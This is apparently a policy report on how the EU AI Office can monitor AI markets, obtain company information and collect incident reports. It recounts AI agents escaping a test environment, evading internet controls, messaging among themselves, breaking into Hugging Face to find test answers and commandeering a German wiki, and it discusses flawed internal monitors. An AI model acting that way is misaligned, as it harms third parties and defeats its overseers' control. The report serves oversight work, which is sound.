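A market can look competitive when all the competitors rely on the same supplier. For example, ten chatbots might have 10% of users each. Six run on model A, three on model B and one on model C. Models A and C run in one company's cloud and model B in another's, and both clouds use chips from the same manufacturer.

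| Layer | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten with 10% each | 1,000 |
| Models | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,600 |
| Clouds | 70%, 30% | 5,800 |
| Chips | 100% | 10,000 |

If model A failed, six of the ten chatbots would fail with it. An official who looked only at the first row would miss this risk and see plenty of choice. Hacker and colleagues call this a monoculture effect. They add that even without an outage, a biased model would spread its errors into hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Separate models may also fail together if developers trained them on similar data. Financial firms that rely on such models could all sell the same assets at once and make a market panic worse.

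The layers also fail in different ways, which the index doesn't capture. An outage at a cloud company stops the chatbots within seconds. If the chip manufacturer stopped deliveries, the installed chips would keep working, and the shortage would mainly affect companies that wanted to expand. A security flaw in the chips, however, could affect every data centre at once.

How quickly customers can switch probably matters more than any of the scores. A customer that can move its chatbot from model A to model B in ten minutes barely depends on model A. To find out, the Office could ask a sample of hospitals, banks and public authorities which models and clouds they use, what they would use instead, and when they last tried the switch. The last question matters because many organisations have a planned backup that they have never tried.

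Financial supervisors already have better data than a sample would provide. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that too many firms depend on. The AI Act has no equivalent for hospitals or public authorities. The registers probably overlap with the Office's own list of models, so it would make sense to start by comparing the two.

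### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities have examined the links between AI companies more closely than anyone else, and some can compel companies to answer questions. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information about their partnerships, using a market-study power that doesn't require it to suspect a company of breaking the law.

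The Commission's staff published their findings a year later. In return for their investments, the cloud companies had received a share of the AI developers' revenue or profits and certain rights to be consulted or to have control. The developers had also committed to spending much of the money on their investors' cloud services. None of this would appear in a table of market shares, where an investor and the developer it finances count as separate companies.

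Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began by asking companies and other interested parties for their views and reading public information. In April 2024, it described more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. France's competition authority also consulted the industry, and in June 2024 it warned about the sector's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. Developers use CUDA to program Nvidia's chips, so they still depend on the company after the chips arrive.

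The CMA could compel answers for a separate investigation of the cloud market. It found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. It published ranges to protect business secrets, so the two companies alone could contribute anywhere from 1,800 to 3,200 points to the HHI.

All these studies took many months, and the AI market has changed a good deal since. They are more useful to the AI Office for deciding what to ask about, such as exclusive contracts and spending commitments, than for current numbers.

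### The borrowing behind AI

Financial supervisors also worry about what they call circular deals, in which an investor's money comes back as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests €10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports €10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a major customer. A bank that lent to both companies then takes losses on two loans it had thought were unrelated.

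The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks the growing links make it more likely that stress in one area will spread to another. Supervisors try to follow how much the companies borrow, what they have promised without formally borrowing, and who would bear the losses.

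#### How much the companies borrow

The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The US Federal Reserve gives a much higher figure, with advanced computing accounting for about 31% of such borrowing this year, up from less than 6% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026).

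The two central banks' figures may be consistent, because they measure different things. The Bank's figure covers bonds from a few cloud companies. The Federal Reserve counted all debt linked to advanced computing, more than $680 billion by October, and compared it only with borrowing by companies outside finance. The 8% and the 31% therefore can't be compared directly, just as weekly user counts can't be compared directly with monthly ones.

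The borrowing was partly expected. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, about half of it financed from outside the companies, mostly through debt.

#### Promises that don't count as debt

A company can commit to huge payments without borrowing. It can sign a lease for an unfinished data centre. It can agree to a take-or-pay contract, under which it pays for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. It can also guarantee a building's future value, agreeing to pay the difference if the building is later worth less.

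Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, costs $27 billion, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of it and Meta owns 20%, and bonds that run for about 24 years pay for the construction. Meta thus avoids most of the upfront cost and keeps the debt off its balance sheet.

Both central banks have tried to add up such commitments:

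| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |
| What the total includes | Leases that haven't started, take-or-pay contracts, guarantees | Existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees, backup facilities |
| Total | More than $3 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |

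*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Bank's list of companies, and *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes what the Bank's total includes. Neither total is a forecast of losses, since a company that does well will pay its rent. Many of the payments are not due for years, and the Federal Reserve warns that its figure is not directly comparable with debt because it doesn't discount future payments.

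#### Who would bear the losses

Lichtenberg explains that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the data centre debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data centre developers and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that the lack of transparency can worsen a sell-off because investors don't know where the risk is.

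The Federal Reserve also asks market participants what worries them. In its autumn survey, 20 of 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. With so few respondents, the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the survey is cheap and quick, and the AI Office could run a similar one among businesses that build on general-purpose models.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of financial authorities from 24 jurisdictions, discussed the same borrowing in Basel on 16 and 17 November. Its members noted that AI companies might default if their revenue or valuations fell short of expectations, according to the Japanese news report *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A year earlier, the Board had mainly worried about high share prices. AI is one of the Board's priorities for 2027, and the Board plans to publish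 its work programme early that year.

In August, Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from frontier AI. The letter calls cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, and urges firms to prepare for failures that hit many of them at once through shared technology. In October, the FSB published 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, including managing their dependence on outside AI suppliers.

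These warnings carry weight, but they are not fully independent of each other, because Andrew Bailey chairs the FSB and is also the governor of the Bank of England.

### Which authority can act

The AI Office can do something about only a few of these problems:

| Problem | Who can act |
|---|---|
| A model helps attackers break into banks | The AI Office, along with cybersecurity agencies and financial supervisors |
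| A very popular model gives politically slanted answers | The AI Office, most clearly if the model is on the systemic-risk list |
| Too many banks depend on one AI supplier | Financial supervisors, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act |
| A cloud company uses its investments to shut out rivals | The Commission's competition department and national competition authorities |
| AI companies can't repay their debts | Central banks and financial supervisors |

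The Office's duty to monitor AI markets lets it track how companies borrow to build data centres and pass on what it learns, but the AI Act gives it no power over that financing. A wave of defaults could harm the European economy more than most faults in a model, but it would fall outside the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The Office also has its own reasons to watch providers' finances. If a provider ran out of money, its customers could lose the model at short notice, and the staff who handle safety and incident reports might be among the first laid off. Copies of an open-weight model would stay in circulation with nobody responsible for fixing them. A sharp fall in the price of a provider's bonds would be an early and publicly visible sign of such trouble. The Office could then ask the provider who will keep up its safety work, and warn the hospitals and public authorities that have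 no tested replacement for its model.

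## Obtaining information that only the companies hold

The price of a provider's bonds is public, but providers don't publish much of the information the AI Office needs. This includes information about unreleased models, how a company's own staff use AI, some safety test results, and logs of customers' requests. Without it, a regulator can reach a different conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had stayed the same apart from one jump. That argument no longer works once the company's internal models are included.

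The Office has six ways to get at such information, listed here from the gentlest to the most forceful:

| Channel | What the Office gets | How fast | How a company can respond without informing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and model reports | The company's own account of its rules, tests and risks | Framework within five business days of approval, model report normally by release | Make vague commitments or give conclusions without the numbers |
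| Informal exchange | Briefings, and whatever documents the company offers | Days or weeks | Choose the documents |
| Simple request for information | Answers to written questions | Weeks | Answer each question literally |
| Binding decision | The same, under a stronger threat of a fine | Some weeks more | Send thousands of pages, or go to court |
| Access to the model | The Office's own test results | Months | Connect a version with all its safeguards on |
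| Fine | Nothing directly | A year or more | Pay, or appeal |

The deadlines in the first row come from the Code of Practice, and the other times are estimates.

### How informative frameworks and model reports are

A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and handling severe risks, and a model report describes how the company applied that policy to one model. Signatories of the Code send both to the Office, in principle without redactions, while the public may see only summaries.

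Companies' published safety frameworks did badly when outsiders graded them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were strict for such a young field, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

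Most companies scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks, so their frameworks do little to help the Office meet its duty to watch for unforeseen ones. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Phrases such as "may consider" also left companies free to decide later whether to pause development. Officials can't use such a framework to predict what a company will do, or to prove afterward that it broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score suggests.

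The Office has started to press companies on some of this. On 17 July 2026, it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with the Code's signatories. These clauses may let a company go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has deployed an unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office wanted companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Without those limits, two companies could each cite the other as the reason to lower their standards.

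Companies are also weak at assigning responsibility for risk internally, since the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a checklist for assigning it. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and describe the allocation in their frameworks, so the Office at least has a person to question.

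Anthropic publishes risk reports that resemble the Code's model reports, and METR has compared some of them with non-public material. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, and found the report's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic relied on a survey about model use that had too few respondents, and the summary of the results counted a missing answer as a negative one.

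The August report had a subtler problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

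METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the models were to that threshold. The Office should therefore insist on a central estimate and a range wherever a report compares a risk with a threshold.

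### From informal talks to formal requests

Until August 2026, the Office had to rely on cooperation. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach then as very cooperative. Informal talks are quick, and an engineer may explain things in a meeting that a lawyer would remove from a letter. But the company decides what to show, and the Act's fines for misleading answers apply only to formal requests.

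The first formal requests, made on 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must not answer it misleadingly, and only a binding decision obliges it to reply. Whether a company may decline one under the AI Act is less clear. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request as the next step, with a fine if the company still doesn't respond, but Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request. Article 101 supports Stan, because it lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine, though the Commission will probably send a second letter first.

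Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv what the Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect a model against theft, whether by people or by an AI, including the physical security of their infrastructure
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

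The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but she said some providers had received none because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. A company can thus delay formal questions by cooperating informally. That may be reasonable, but it leaves the Office with fewer written answers to hold the company to later.

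A company can answer questions like these truthfully and still reveal little. If the Office asks how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, the company can describe its monitoring system without revealing how well it works. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing such a system at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

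The Office would learn more if it asked for existing records instead of descriptions, because lawyers can soften descriptions much more easily. For example, it could request every alert from the monitoring system that staff rated as serious between 1 June and 31 August, with the time someone first looked at each one.

### The questions about models that broke out

News came in October that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

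The scientific panel has contributed to the Office's questions since its special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about all instances in which models breached containment, whether these affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Commission has not disclosed any answers or announced a finding against either company.

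The question about all breaches is the most valuable of these because the panel's experts were concerned that many incidents go unreported. But a company could easily answer it narrowly, by counting only the escapes that reached the open internet or only those that an employee happened to notice. The Office should define a breach in the request and ask how the company searched its logs.

The companies could also argue that the Office has no right to ask. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly excludes development and testing, and calls it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent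 into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official answered, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but considers the Act enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market.

On that view, an escape that affected nobody in the Union would fall outside the Act, yet the Office asked about all escapes. A court might disagree, but the Office can reasonably argue that it can't tell which escapes affected the Union until it has seen the whole list, and that an escape during testing is also evidence about the safety practices behind the models a company already sells in Europe.

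In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission also sent demands of more than 50 pages each to the same two companies on 14 October, and it plans to compel top executives to testify, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Testimony makes it harder to give a narrow answer, because an official can follow up immediately. Article 91 of the AI Act mentions documents and information but not testimony, so the AI Office would probably have to send another written request and wait for the reply.

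### Access to the model, and fines

If written answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself, through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The Office then no longer has to rely on the company's reported test results, but it can test only the version that the company connects. If all the public product's safeguards are switched on, the model may refuse a dangerous task that it could easily do. The request should therefore specify the version, ask for a copy without the usual refusals, and set the amount of computation per question. Even full access to a model reveals little about how the company uses it internally.

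The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million would risk up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. A fine doesn't produce information by itself, and it will deter a company from staying silent only if the company would lose less by answering honestly. A provider that expected its answer to get its model withdrawn might prefer to pay the fine, so in the worst cases the Office can't rely on that threat and needs the power to test or restrict the model.

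### Usage data

At the July meeting with signatories, the Office also explained how analyzing a model's use after release can support post-market monitoring. CADE reports that usage data can complement pre-release tests and help providers assess risks. Customers use a model in ways that no evaluator thought of, and only the provider, or whoever hosts the model, has the logs.

A provider can sort conversations with an automatic filter and report only totals, such as the number of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, so the Office does not need to read anyone's conversations. The Office should interpret these totals carefully, because the filter makes mistakes. Suppose customers have 100 million conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them are real attempts. If the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags about 900 real cases and 100,000 harmless ones.

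Suppose the provider improves the filter so that it wrongly flags only 0.01%. The total falls from about 101,000 to 11,000, although customers' behavior hasn't changed. An official who saw only the totals would conclude that misuse had fallen sharply. The Office should ask for each total to come with the filter's error rates and the results of a hand-checked sample.

Providers also have no logs to analyse when people run open-weight models on private computers, or when contracts with business customers forbid the provider to keep their data. These options appeal to anyone with something to hide, so a low total of detected misuse is weak evidence that there is little misuse.

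### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is a good test of how much a willing company will disclose. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented and saying it included metrics from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

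METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny lists the estimates behind this:

| Measurement | Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
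| The same index with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

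Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said competitors could use this information to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that the public figures are only part of the evidence, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

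The missing evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. This supports having a second expert review the evidence, because two careful people could draw different conclusions from the same data.

#### What a regulator could have required

The AI Office could have used Article 91 to ask Anthropic for the redacted material, as long as it tied the request to the company's duties, such as assessing the risk that people lose control of a model. That risk is harder to assess when a company's models increasingly build their successors, so the material was plausibly relevant to that duty. But Anthropic could have invoked the Act's exception for research and development, at least for models it used only internally.

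The Office could more easily have justified a second request, for figures on how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped a planned check of this division partway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR could only report that the check had been dropped. Anthropic has signed the Code, which requires signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate resources, and the European Commission counts computing power among them. The Office could have requested the figures on that basis alone.

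METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The Office doesn't need an invitation, so it can be blunter. But companies may let fewer evaluators in if they expect the Office to demand everything those evaluators saw. The Office could reduce this risk by asking every leading provider for the same figures, whether or not that provider has hosted evaluators.

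The public would still not have seen the evidence, because the Office must also protect trade secrets. But after reading the full material, the Office could have said publicly whether it agreed with METR. In the United States, the writer Kelsey Piper has suggested a congressional subpoena, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

The Office is now considering how to make such reviews routine. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period.

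Anthropic has already given outside evaluators access to its internal AI tools. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company gave METR's team equipment and workspace but kept the authority to require certain redactions. The article also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests should matter especially to a regulator, because it needs to compare companies and can't do that with findings from six people at only one of them.

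The workshop's draft questions cover much of what went wrong or nearly went wrong at Anthropic:

- **Scope.** Who resolves a dispute if evaluators want to look at something new? Anthropic could drop the check on computing power because nobody else had a say.
- **Redaction.** On what grounds may a provider remove or delay material, and for how long? A time limit seems sensible, because a training method that rivals would love to copy today may be common knowledge in two years.
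- **Independence.** Should there be cooling-off periods? One member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Embedded evaluators can find things that nobody would know to request, because they see which charts the staff look at every morning. But they may grow sympathetic to the staff after working alongside them for a year. Rotating evaluators, which the Office also mentions, would reduce this risk, although each new evaluator would need weeks to learn how the company works.

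### Secrecy, security and burden

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. Both are good reasons not to publish a document, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary and have adequate cybersecurity. According to the European Commission, each of the panel's experts has signed a confidentiality declaration.

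Signed agreements don't prevent hacking, though. The panel has 60 members, and every additional copy of a training method is another target for rivals and foreign intelligence services. If a leak helped other developers catch up, it could also speed up the race that worries the Office. The most sensitive material should therefore stay on the company's premises. Officials could read it there and take away only their conclusions and a record of which documents they saw, so that they can request those documents again if a case goes to court.

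The third objection is that answering the questions takes too much work. OpenAI and Anthropic had to deal with American and European questions about the same events in the same month, and the staff who know the answers are probably the ones who should be fixing the problems. Large companies can hire more lawyers, but a long questionnaire is a serious expense for a small developer. The Office can reduce the work by asking for records that already exist, reusing earlier answers and sending the safety questions only to providers of the most capable models. It should be less sympathetic when a company says that listing its own containment failures would take months, because the company should already have that list.

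### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office gets answers only to the questions it thinks to ask, so it depends on people to come forward with the rest. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (businesses that build products on someone else's model), in addition to its whistleblower tool.

Article 89 gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model's provider has broken the rules. They are likely to notice missing documentation, or a model that behaves differently after an unannounced update. But many depend on the provider they would be complaining about, and they know little about what happens inside it. Complaints from the public will probably be more numerous and less specific, so the Office may learn most from sudden increases in complaints about the same model.

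An employee can tell the Office about an unreleased model or a test result omitted from a report. EU law forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of the Act, but most leading developers are American, and the law may do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco. Staff may also misread what they see, or have a grudge. The Office can therefore use tips to decide what to request from the company. If an engineer mentions an internal memo from 3 September, the Office can request that memo rather than rely on the engineer's account of it.

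The Office must do this without revealing the engineer's identity. Requesting a memo that only five people have read practically identifies the source, so the Office should request a whole category of documents that includes it. The case file could also expose the engineer, because companies under investigation can normally see the evidence against them. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from 19 November, calls for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. The draft regulation covers proceedings about AI systems, but someone who reports a problem with a model needs the same protection.

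## Collecting and counting incidents

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so the AI Office does not have to rely on voluntary tips to learn about them. The Office can also use what victims, journalists and researchers find. It will still see only some of what goes wrong, so it needs a way to estimate how much it is missing.

### What providers must report, and how soon

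Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, providers must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the full text.

DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

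- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The Code of Practice sets one for companies that have signed it, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

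| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The signatory then updates the Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

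The five-day deadline is a little odd, because a cybersecurity breach isn't one of the Act's four outcomes. A breach that does no serious harm has a deadline in the Code, but arguably the Act creates no duty to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out another gap, that no deadline obviously applies when a model's unintended behaviour has no concrete consequence.

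Companies have good reason to read the definition narrowly. Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code tries to weaken that incentive by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This probably helps a bit, though investigators can still use a report to decide where to start looking.

Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but it will have little effect until the rules on those systems apply.

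### California's narrower duty

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in January 2026 with SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

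The 15 days match the EU's longest deadline, but far fewer events have to be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the law's four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

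California goes further than the EU by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES, the state's emergency office. But the law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack, so outside researchers can't use them to count incidents.

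### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages through OpenAI's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

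OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents obtained limited private data and credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

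The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led OpenAI to discover this, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had detected the intruders itself.

| Who learned of it | When | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | By 16 July | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
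| The AI Office | Probably 20 or 21 July | OpenAI |
| The public | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| California's emergency office | Probably 21 July | OpenAI's public statement |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes the report to law enforcement. The other dates are less certain, and the sources contradict each other about the AI Office.

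Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public", as *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also states that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

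The official's account is more believable, since the Commission knows what it received and Benifei was criticising it from outside. Benifei may well be right about Parliament, which had no claim to a report. But the Office can have known for about a day at most before everyone else did, because OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July and published its statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI would have easily met the Code's five-day deadline, even though the Commission did not yet have the power to fine it. It's less clear whether the eight days before the alert should count against a company. The Code's deadlines run from when the company knows about an incident, so weak monitoring gives it more time. The Office should therefore ask in every case when the event began as well as when the company noticed it.

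### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required a report on this incident but may not require one on future incidents. The reason seems to be that GPT-5.6 Sol took part. That model was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance notes, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 applies only once a company has placed a model on the market.

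Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the Act's exemption for research and testing probably covers even the July incident. But the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this exclusion applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

Bastians and Herbosch seem to have the better case on the July incident, because a product on the European market was involved in an attack on another company. The Office may not have that argument for the next incident. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to run their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, so the incidents the Office most needs to hear about could be the ones a company can most easily argue are exempt.

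California's law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena had reached much the same view in July. Nobody was injured, which excluded three of the law's four categories, and it was doubtful that the incident met the fourth, which requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also object that the fourth category makes a company judge how dangerous an incident was before it has to give the state the information needed to judge that.

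Companies would have to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. To keep the burden down, a company could send a short notice first and the details after it had dealt with the problem. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its AI law, which the company once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

#### The wiki and RubyGems

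Two smaller OpenAI cases show how unevenly the EU's definition works. In spring 2026, the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis points out that nothing in the Act's definition obviously fits this. OpenAI filed a formal report anyway. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September but did not disclose when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

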